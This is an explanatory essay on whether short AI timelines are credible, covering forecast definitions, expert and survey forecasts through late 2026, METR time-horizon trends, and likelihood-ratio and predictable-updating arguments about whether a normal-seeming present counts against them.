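# Are short AI timelines credible, and does it count against them that the present feels normal?

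## What is a short AI timeline, and who expects one?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all cognitive work as well as people, though forecasters define it in different ways and the differences matter. A timeline now counts as short if it puts the chance of AI matching top human experts at nearly all cognitive work within roughly five years at about 50% or higher. As of the end of 2026, that means by about 2031. Some researchers have much shorter timelines. Many other people reject short timelines, often because they see no sign of so large a change in daily life, their own use of AI or the economy.

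Timelines called "short" used to be longer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued for a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. A 2016 post she cites took 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance by 2036. One reader replied that this shift had happened mainly in tech circles, and that a room of computational physicists had laughed two months earlier when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them.

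### Why a median is not a date

Careful forecasters spread probability over many possible dates, often leaving some for "not this century". People commonly summarize such a forecast by its median or its mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the mode is the single most likely year. For AI, the median is later than the mode because the event cannot arrive earlier than now but could take a very long time.

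Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the best-known forecasters with short timelines. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes the probability distribution Kokotajlo then held for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The median was 2030, so reaching 2031 without such AI would be about as likely as not and would hardly refute the forecast. Ord worries that most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

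*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. The authors chose that year because it was their modal, or single most likely, year. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. When their group, the AI Futures Project, released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that its forecasts had moved much later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group replied that the newspapers had compared an old mode with a new figure of a different kind. The forecasts had still lengthened, however, and by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2030 and Lifland's was the start of 2035. Ten months later, both forecasters shortened their timelines sharply.

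### Which event the date belongs to

Forecasters also put dates on different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen things that "timelines" can refer to, including the first system with a particular ability, the first impact in the physical world, the point when humans are no longer involved in AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These could be months or decades apart, depending on what one believes about the steps between them.

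The AI Futures Project uses two milestones that are common in the current debate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the first, a superhuman AI researcher, roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The second, top-expert-dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so can automate all white-collar work. A system could reach the first milestone and still be poor at legal work. The group expects the second to follow soon after the first, because automated researchers would quickly build better AI. Someone who doubts this can accept an early date for the first milestone and still expect the second to be decades away.

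AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish on AI, asks about an even broader milestone, "high-level machine intelligence". *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) quotes the group's definition, under which unaided machines can accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Read literally, that includes plumbing and nursing as well as office work, and it adds a condition on cost.

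The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI specialists, economists and forecasters, excludes physical work from its definition of AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

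None of these milestones requires any visible change in the economy. A company could own a superhuman AI researcher for some time before it showed in employment or output figures. Ord, however, uses a threshold that would be visible, which is AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were bad. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

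### Forecasts as of late 2026

The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are among the shortest. On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that each of them now thought the superhuman AI researcher would more likely than not arrive during 2027. That forecast explicitly assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of the superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because METR, an independent evaluation organisation, had estimated how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic.

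Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the direction was right but some of the reactions were overdone. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He gives the speed of AI's advance in mathematics as a major reason. He argues that most of what AI companies need from research resembles the well-specified math problems on which AI has done so well.

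Patel still has his older doubts about present models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he recalls arguing for a year and a half that weak learning abilities hold these systems back, and he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a model like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. His short timeline depends on AI first speeding up AI research, which then removes the weakness.

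Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this loop will run so far on a fixed supply of computing power. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together in late November and asked each for the probability that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%, and they agreed that these probabilities were not hugely different. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is usually called a long timeline, yet he sees about a 20% chance of such an explosion within little more than two years.

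Larger groups give much later dates. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked how likely it is that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they will agree if they do. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. Assuming the panel does agree, the median expert gave a 25% chance of that happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting tournaments, also answered 80% and gave 2047 as the year.

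Multiplying the two answers gives the typical expert about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). Even odds overall come later, in the late 2050s, because they require a conditional probability of 62.5%, midway between the 2050 and 2065 marks. These figures are rough, since the two medians may not come from the same person. The superforecasters' date comes from a group that has underestimated recent progress more than AI experts have, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

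*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) is the biggest survey and one of the oldest. Its journal version appeared in October 2025, but the 2,778 researchers, who had all published at leading AI venues, answered in October 2023. Together they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. In the 2022 round, the 50% date was 2060. In a July 2025 reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Katja Grace wrote that results from a 2024 round should be out soon. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still used the 2023 round as the most recent large survey.

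Dean and Lifland (2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*) ran a smaller survey about a year later, from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and its 421 respondents expected much shorter timelines. Their median for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. People who choose to fill in a survey about AI milestones are probably not typical of AI researchers, let alone of the public.

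| Who | When asked or published | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least equal to the best experts in every field | Expected by 2030 |
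| Erdil, speaking to Patel | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI beyond any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, speaking to Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP experts, from the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, non-physical work, with a cost limit | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, from the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
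| 421 survey respondents, from Dean and Lifland | November 2024–January 2025 | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | Median 2030 |
| 2,778 AI researchers, from Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines better at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey, from Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |

### How much of the gap is definition?

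The dates in the last two rows are 69 years apart, which is strange because an occupation is made of tasks. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could, on the face of it, do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, explain the later date by saying that the occupation question requires economic deployment as well as ability. That seems to be a mistake, because AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* says that both questions are about when automation will be feasible. If so, most of the gap comes from the wording. People may picture a surgeon or a judge when they read "occupation" and something smaller when they read "task". Whatever the cause, a survey median that can move by decades when the wording changes is weak evidence for any particular decade.

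Definitions explain much less of the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. LEAP sets a lower standard of skill, that of a 90th-percentile professional rather than the top experts, and does not require AI to do every task. It does add a cost limit, commercial release and the agreement of most of the panel. These conditions could delay the date, but they seem unlikely to add two decades. Erdil and Kokotajlo were forecasting the same event and still differed by a factor of more than two. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that, across the field, people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

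Some of the difference between these forecasts comes from when they were made. LEAP's panel answered about six months before the METR estimate, and Patel's reversal came within three months of that autumn. Nobody knows how the panel would answer today. *Futures with Digital Minds* notes that the median date for the first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, so a three-year-old forecast may be a poor guide to what the same people think now. Publication dates can make a forecast look more recent than it is. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives a median of 2040–2050 for high-level machine intelligence, similar to current expert figures, but its respondents answered in 2012 and 2013.

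Short timelines are common inside the AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" was possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The statement gives no date, and the companies have an interest in being thought close. But the signatories asked for tools to slow development down, which people promoting their companies would not ordinarily do.

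The public disagrees with AI companies more on some questions than on others. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, their own employer or publisher. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults, which is still a large minority for such a bold claim. More than half of the staff thought AI could handle at least four fifths of their own current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. This second gap may partly reflect differences between the jobs, since AI is better at software work than at most Americans' jobs.

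## Does a normal-seeming present count against short timelines?

People who doubt short timelines because the present looks normal point to their own lives, their own use of AI, or the economy.

Some people notice that they work, shop and pay rent much as they did before ChatGPT, and suspect that only people without more pressing problems worry about AGI. In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) complains that elites are obsessed with the end of the world while "Most people have bigger problems", and recalls an archbishop who told the English in 1014 that the world was nearing its end. Robbins is writing about predictions of doom, not dates for AGI, but people could easily make the same complaint about those dates.

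Other people judge by the AI they use themselves, which makes silly mistakes. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told Patel in April 2025 that these people hear company heads predict AGI in three years and superintelligence in five, and think this is crazy because today's AI systems are chatbots.

The economic version of the argument is that such a large change would already be visible in the economy. The writer Freddie deBoer made a similar argument when he offered Alexander a bet in 2026 that the US economy would stay basically normal through February 2029. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes deBoer's reasoning that if AI is about to revolutionize everything, "we should see massive economic disruption". deBoer wins only if every condition on a list holds. The LessWrong user zeshen reproduces the list, which includes unemployment of no more than 18%, real GDP between 30% below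 and 35% above its February 2026 level, and productivity growth that never exceeds 8% in a year.

One sceptic combined the arguments from use and from the economy in two online essays in 2025. The first, in April, predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. The second, in October, put the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1%. The sceptic argued, among other things, that chatbots gave answers in which an event in 2025 had caused one in 2024, that they failed at puzzles almost anyone can solve, that progress looked slow, and that AI had done little for productivity. A critic asked why a new approach to AI could not go from obscure papers to AGI in seven years, given how far language models had come since 2018. The sceptic answered that this part of the case was an intuition formed by watching the field.

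Some sceptics don't rely on impressions of the present. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They add that readers who moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may not have understood that view.

### What has become of the 2025 claims

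The claim that progress is slow and incremental has held up worst. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-related tasks. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The essays and the discussion below them record progress even on the puzzles that the sceptic had chosen as a fair test. The best models scored below 5% in April 2025, and by October the sceptic said only that they scored below 30%.

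The October essay also said that AI would not improve rapidly at agentic work, meaning tasks in which a model takes many steps on its own. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected fast improvement but came to think even that forecast was too low. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports that by March, a model released only two and a half months after the previous leader had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. METR's tasks were by then too easy to measure such a model well, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original guess, though the change of tasks makes the two hard to compare.

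The October essay also claimed that language models had produced trillions of words without a single novel scientific discovery. In the discussion that followed, the sceptic agreed that a model which read the mathematical literature and came up with new proofs would count as having a novel idea. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists what AI did in the following year. It found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Then a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Because a human helped with that last proof, it does not quite meet the sceptic's test, but the essay's claim that these systems have discovered nothing is no longer true.

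The April essay claimed that most AI experts put AGI closer to 50 or 100 years away than 5 or 10, which was doubtful even when it appeared. In the large 2023 survey, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 22 years after the essay's publication. Only the survey answers about whole occupations fit the longer range.

The sceptic had a stronger case about what benchmarks leave out. As the October essay pointed out, software has to be able to grade nearly all benchmarks, but it cannot grade much of the intellectual work that people do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures of AI ability, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. Companies can check answers automatically in those fields and use the results for training, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

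METR's latest results also support this. Models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff judged useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI looks less capable in data from inside AI companies than it does on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an estimated time horizon for the best models with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimate for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons on real work of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is Naam's conversion from a general index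 of AI ability, not a METR measurement. Naam also considers whether some of the companies' tasks were impossible and whether Anthropic, which has published less, is well ahead. Even if those points account for much of the gap, users who find AI less reliable than its benchmark scores suggest are probably noticing a real difference.

The sceptic's economic claim has also held up fairly well, since AI's overall effects on the economy are still small compared with what the models can do. How much should this evidence lower confidence in a short timeline?

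### The likelihood ratio

An observation counts against a hypothesis only if it is less probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio, which measures this, is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 1 means the observation favors neither hypothesis, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more the observation counts against the first.

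Take someone who starts out giving a short timeline a 30% chance. Suppose that a normal-seeming present has a probability of 0.8 if the short timeline is true and 0.95 if it is not. These numbers are only for illustration. Now imagine 1,000 people in 1,000 worlds that fit this description. In 300 of the worlds the short timeline is true, and 240 of those look normal today. In the other 700 it is false, and 665 of those look normal. Someone who looks out of the window and sees a normal world is therefore in one of 905 worlds, of which 240 are on a short timeline:

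240 / (240 + 665) ≈ 27%

A normal-seeming present lowers the probability of short timelines only from 30% to about 27%, because the likelihood ratio (0.8 / 0.95, or about 0.84) is close to 1.

A normal present counts more heavily against a short timeline that predicted visible upheaval by now. Suppose a normal present has a probability of only 0.3 if the short timeline is true. Then just 90 of the 300 short-timeline worlds look normal, and the probability of a short timeline falls to 90 / (90 + 665), or about 12%, which is less than half the original probability.

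The two cases differ only in what the theory led people to expect by this date. A person who says "if that were true, we would have noticed by now" is in effect choosing 0.3 or lower, and needs a reason for that choice. The feeling that such a future is outlandish is not such a reason, because it would be just as strong if the change were two years away.

This evidence is easy to count more than once. A year of normal days does not amount to 365 separate observations, since on almost any theory one normal day follows another. Applying the ratio of 0.84 ten times would lower 30% to 7% without any new information. Similarly, an unchanged daily life and an unremarkable economy are largely the same fact and should count about once.

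Silly mistakes, such as muddling a date, are weak evidence against short timelines because they are only slightly less likely if timelines are short than if they are long. AI's abilities are very uneven, and the same technology that muddles dates has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The mistakes would count heavily if AI became good at everything at the same rate, because a system close to top-expert level would then have stopped making them. The models' failure at designing evaluations is stronger evidence. Designing good tests is part of AI research, and a company would need AI to do it well before it could rely on automated researchers alone. Someone who expects that to happen during 2027 should be at least a little surprised that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful in late 2026.

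### Why steady growth looks quiet until late

One reason to choose a number nearer 0.8 than 0.3 is that a quantity growing exponentially can be far below a threshold a year before crossing it. Suppose that people notice nothing until some quantity crosses a threshold, and that the quantity doubles every 3.6 months. It then doubles 3.33 times a year, which is about tenfold growth (2 to the power of 3.33). One year before the crossing, it is at about 10% of the threshold, and two years before, at about 1%. The table compares this with a doubling time of seven months, roughly the trend Williams gives for time horizons since 2019.

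| Time before crossing the threshold | Level if it doubles every 3.6 months | Level if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.1% | 3% |
| 2 years | 1% | 9% |
| 1 year | 10% | 30% |
| 6 months | 31% | 55% |

An observer two years before the crossing is right to say that the quantity is nowhere near the threshold, but wrong to conclude that the crossing must be decades away. This mistake is easier to make when growth is fast, because there is less warning.

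The toy case exaggerates how quiet things would be before the threshold, though. A model that can do a tenth of a job is already useful to whoever has the job, so some signs should appear early. Also, no one knows which time horizon, if any, would amount to matching top experts.

The measured time horizons may also be inaccurate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would move the crossing by only about four months. Even Naam's factor of 133 would delay it by just over two years if the growth rate stayed the same.

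An error in the growth rate would matter much more. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. If that continues, every remaining doubling will take longer, and the delay could be far more than two years. A few months of data from one company cannot settle whether growth has slowed, but Naam's argument is a better objection to short timelines than the fact that daily life feels normal.

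The doublings may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to re-estimate how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons may have required little improvement in ability. However, the relation was close to linear outside that range, and the leading models passed it some time ago.

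The toy case's most important omission is that trends can flatten. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* compares extrapolating a trend without knowing its cause to watching a car accelerate and concluding that it will eventually pass the speed of light. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives a specific reason to expect a slowdown. It attributes much of the recent speed of progress to companies putting a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Once that share is large, it cannot keep growing so fast, so the post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. It put the rate at the time at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

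A trend that will flatten can look just like one that won't. For example, a quantity on an S-shaped (logistic) curve that levels off at half the threshold will never cross it. Its growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of its ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the threshold, it has reached 2% of its ceiling and is growing only 2% more slowly than a true exponential. At 10% of the threshold, it has reached 20% of its ceiling, and its doubling time has lengthened from 3.6 months to about 4.5. That change would be hard to detect with confidence intervals as wide as those Cotra describes.

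The present would feel normal on either curve, so the fact that it does is not evidence of which curve AI is on. The arithmetic shows that a large change could be coming without being visible yet, but it doesn't show that timelines are short. Support for short timelines has to come from evidence about what is driving the trend.

### Which theories the objection can reach

A normal present counts against theories that predict large economic effects early. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has long expected a fairly gradual transition in which the world economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. World output normally takes decades to double, so a four-year doubling would be obvious. Anyone who accepts that picture and also expects top-expert AI by 2028 should expect to see an enormous boom now. The absence of a boom counts against holding both views together, and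 is close to the 12% case above.

A normal-seeming present does not show whether the early date or the gradual picture is wrong. One can keep the gradual picture and expect a later date, or keep the early date and conclude that the change will be more sudden than expected, with life looking ordinary to most people until shortly before it happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has long defended the idea of a sudden transition, and some of those who agree regard the small economic effects of today's very capable models as support for this view.

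Kling's view of deBoer's bet suggests that even three more normal years might prove little. He gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, setting aside the condition that no occupational category loses half its jobs, which he thinks was rash. He still rejects deBoer's scepticism, because he expects many or all of the bet's benchmarks to be breached within six or eight years. Someone with that view already thinks a normal economy in early 2029 is more likely than not, so seeing one should change their mind only modestly.

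The objection barely weakens the AI Futures Project's view, because a company could have a superhuman AI researcher before most people saw anything unusual. On a view like this, a normal present in late 2026 is almost as probable as on a long timeline, and 0.8 may even be too small.

The sceptic of 2025 pointed out a drawback of that protection. The idea that AI is unimpressive today and will far surpass people within a few years is compatible with almost any level of AI performance. People could have said it before ChatGPT, before a program beat the best human players at Go, or before the neural networks of 2012 transformed image recognition, and some did. The likelihood ratio shows why this is a weakness. If a theory makes every possible present equally probable, no observation can raise or lower its probability. So believers who cite the mathematics of 2026 as support must be able to say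 what they would have concluded from a year without it.

A theory can escape this problem by making predictions that can be checked outside daily life. The AI Futures Project's forecasts do so by specifying how much AI should be speeding up AI research at each stage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR estimate that tests these forecasts. It found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved at roughly twice the rate of the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the difference. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. A finding that AI had not sped up research at all would have counted against the forecasts, so this result should count in their favour, and considerably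 more than the normal feel of daily life counts against them.

Outsiders cannot check it properly, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. If a short timeline would first show in research inside a few companies, then ordinary experience is a poor guide, because the public cannot see that research clearly. People outside the companies also have some reason to be cautious about what they hear from inside.

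### "Nothing ever happens"

Traders on prediction markets have a saying that "nothing ever happens", meaning that the status quo survives more often than people expect and that those who bet against dramatic outcomes usually win. It is a good rule of thumb. Williams makes the same point about AI ("Crazy things rarely happen") and counts it among the reasons to doubt that superintelligence is near.

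Some people who expect a dramatic future accept the rule's record. The economist Bryan Caplan has a bet with Holden Karnofsky, who has written extensively about the risks of advanced AI. Under the terms Caplan gives in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, gross world product is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period, but he took the bet anyway. Ignoring interest, he breaks even on average if his chance of winning is one in six.

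Karnofsky's position is consistent because the rule can be right almost every time without helping anyone identify the exceptions. Suppose an event happens once in a century. Someone who predicts every January that it will not happen that year is right 99 times out of 100, but makes the same prediction in the year it does. To recognize that year in advance, a forecaster needs evidence that would look different in that year than in the others.

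The rule is a good reason to start with a low probability for any claim that the world will be transformed by a given date. But someone who has already used it to arrive at 30%, or at 3%, cannot count it again as new evidence from the present.

For AI, the forecast also depends heavily on whether "nothing" means that things stay as they are or that they keep changing as they have been. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. The first reading implied that it would still be about an hour in November 2026, while the second implied about seven hours, based on the long-run trend of doubling every seven months. METR's figure for that November was up to 27 hours.

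## Do people systematically discount futures unlike the present?

Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving within five years may have good reasons, or may simply find the idea too strange. People with short timelines often suspect the latter. They think sceptics judge a future less likely the more it differs from the present. On AI risk forums, this habit goes by names such as the weirdness heuristic.

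Discounting futures unlike the present is usually a good habit. A very different world generally requires many separate changes, and if ten independent changes each have a 50% chance, the chance of all ten is about 0.1%. But some very different worlds require only one or two changes. A future that depends on two independent developments, each 80% likely, has a probability of 64%, even if it sounds like science fiction. The habit also fails over long periods, when it would be strange for everything to stay the same.

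The usual example is flight. In October 1903 a New York Times editorial guessed that aeroplanes would take between one and ten million years to develop, and the Wright brothers flew 69 days later. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine", nine years before Enrico Fermi achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction. These cases show that strange futures sometimes arrive, but they can't show that people reject such futures too often, because few people remember the editorials that mocked the thousands of inventions that did fail.

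### Believing something without feeling it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more careful version of the charge, mainly against himself. His essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) is about the chance that AI with the wrong aims causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, but most of its reasoning also applies to timelines.

Carlsmith first heard of the risk of an AI catastrophe at a picnic in 2013, and laughed. He later read the arguments and thought them strong enough to take seriously, but he says that only his head was convinced and his gut still expected normality. He could picture a nuclear war, but when he tried to picture an AI catastrophe he got little further than "nano-bots". He remembers looking at farmland from a bus and wondering whether he was supposed to imagine it all covered in computers.

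The mismatch lasted even though Carlsmith followed AI closely and expected language models to improve fast. When he tried the models of early 2023, part of him was still surprised. That April, researchers put 25 AI agents into a simulated town, where they did things like hold a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith saw a picture of the town and felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation. A friend had told him months earlier that such experiments were coming, and he had agreed, so he had learned almost nothing new and his view should hardly have changed.

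He compares this to how people think about war and death. Recruits may know the trenches will be terrible and still be shocked by them. Everyone knows they will die, but a diagnosis makes it feel real. In both cases the earlier calm was poor evidence about what would happen.

### How far one can expect to change one's mind

People can often predict which way new evidence will move them. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect to become surer when they open the newspaper. But there is a 1% chance that their confidence will fall to zero, and this unlikely large fall balances the likely small rise. A coherent person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

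Carlsmith's example uses GPT-6, which was still well in the future when he wrote. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. But because they haven't seen a scary smart model, they may not imagine one vividly and may put the chance of catastrophe in that case at only 20%, which lowers the total to 18%. If they would say 50% after seeing the model, 18% is too low by their own standards.

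It follows that nobody should think there is more than a 1/k chance that their probability for something will ever grow k-fold. Suppose a person gives top-expert AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2031. If that estimate is accurate, the AI arrives on time in 50 out of 1,000 such cases. If the person's estimate rose to 50% in 200 of the 1,000 cases, and that estimate was also accurate, the AI would arrive in 100 of those 200, which is more than the 50 total. The estimate can reach 50% in at most 100 cases, so the person should think there is at most a 10% chance of ever becoming that confident.

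| Probability today | Possible later probability | Highest chance one can give to ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.00002% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

The last row starts from an estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe that the philosopher David Thorstad once gave. He has since called that estimate too generous, and he also doubts that estimating this risk is methodologically sound.

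The rule counts most against people who dismiss short timelines now but can easily imagine being persuaded. Suppose someone gives a short timeline a 1% chance, but would raise that to 10% if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and thinks such a proof is 30% likely. Their probability should already be at least 3% (0.3 × 0.1), so 1% is too low even before any proof appears.

Carlsmith caught himself in a similar mistake. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together, these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is built (0.05 / 0.65). But when he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

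The same limit applies to someone 99.99% certain of catastrophe, who should give less than a 1% chance to their confidence ever falling as low as 99%. The averaging rule also limits how often forecasters can expect to swing back and forth. A forecaster at 20% can expect at most a 2/3 chance of rising to 30%, and from there at most a 7/8 chance of returning to 20%. The round trip therefore has at most a 58% chance, and ten round trips have less than a half-percent chance. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026. One such swing is unremarkable, but a forecaster who expects many more is probably letting the news move their forecast too much.

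However, the rule can show only that a person's present calm is inconsistent with the alarm they expect to feel later, not which one is mistaken. Someone who knows they will be badly shaken by the next model could fix the inconsistency by worrying more now or by planning to be less impressed then.

### When to trust the gut

Carlsmith knows this, and calls it a judgment call. Someone with a phobia of flying will think a crash more likely once on board, but shouldn't raise their estimate in advance to match. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self because that person will have seen more, and he does so equally if his future self turns out to be less afraid. He also thinks a gut feeling against an argument can be a sign that the argument is wrong. People who urge others to ignore their instincts are sometimes trying to get past a useful defence.

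He also describes an error that matters more for the objection from present experience. When AI does something that people once expected to find alarming, they are still sitting in the same apartment. They may be tempted to conclude that this can't have been the alarming thing, because it is happening in ordinary life. So life can still feel normal after the events that people said would make it stop feeling that way.

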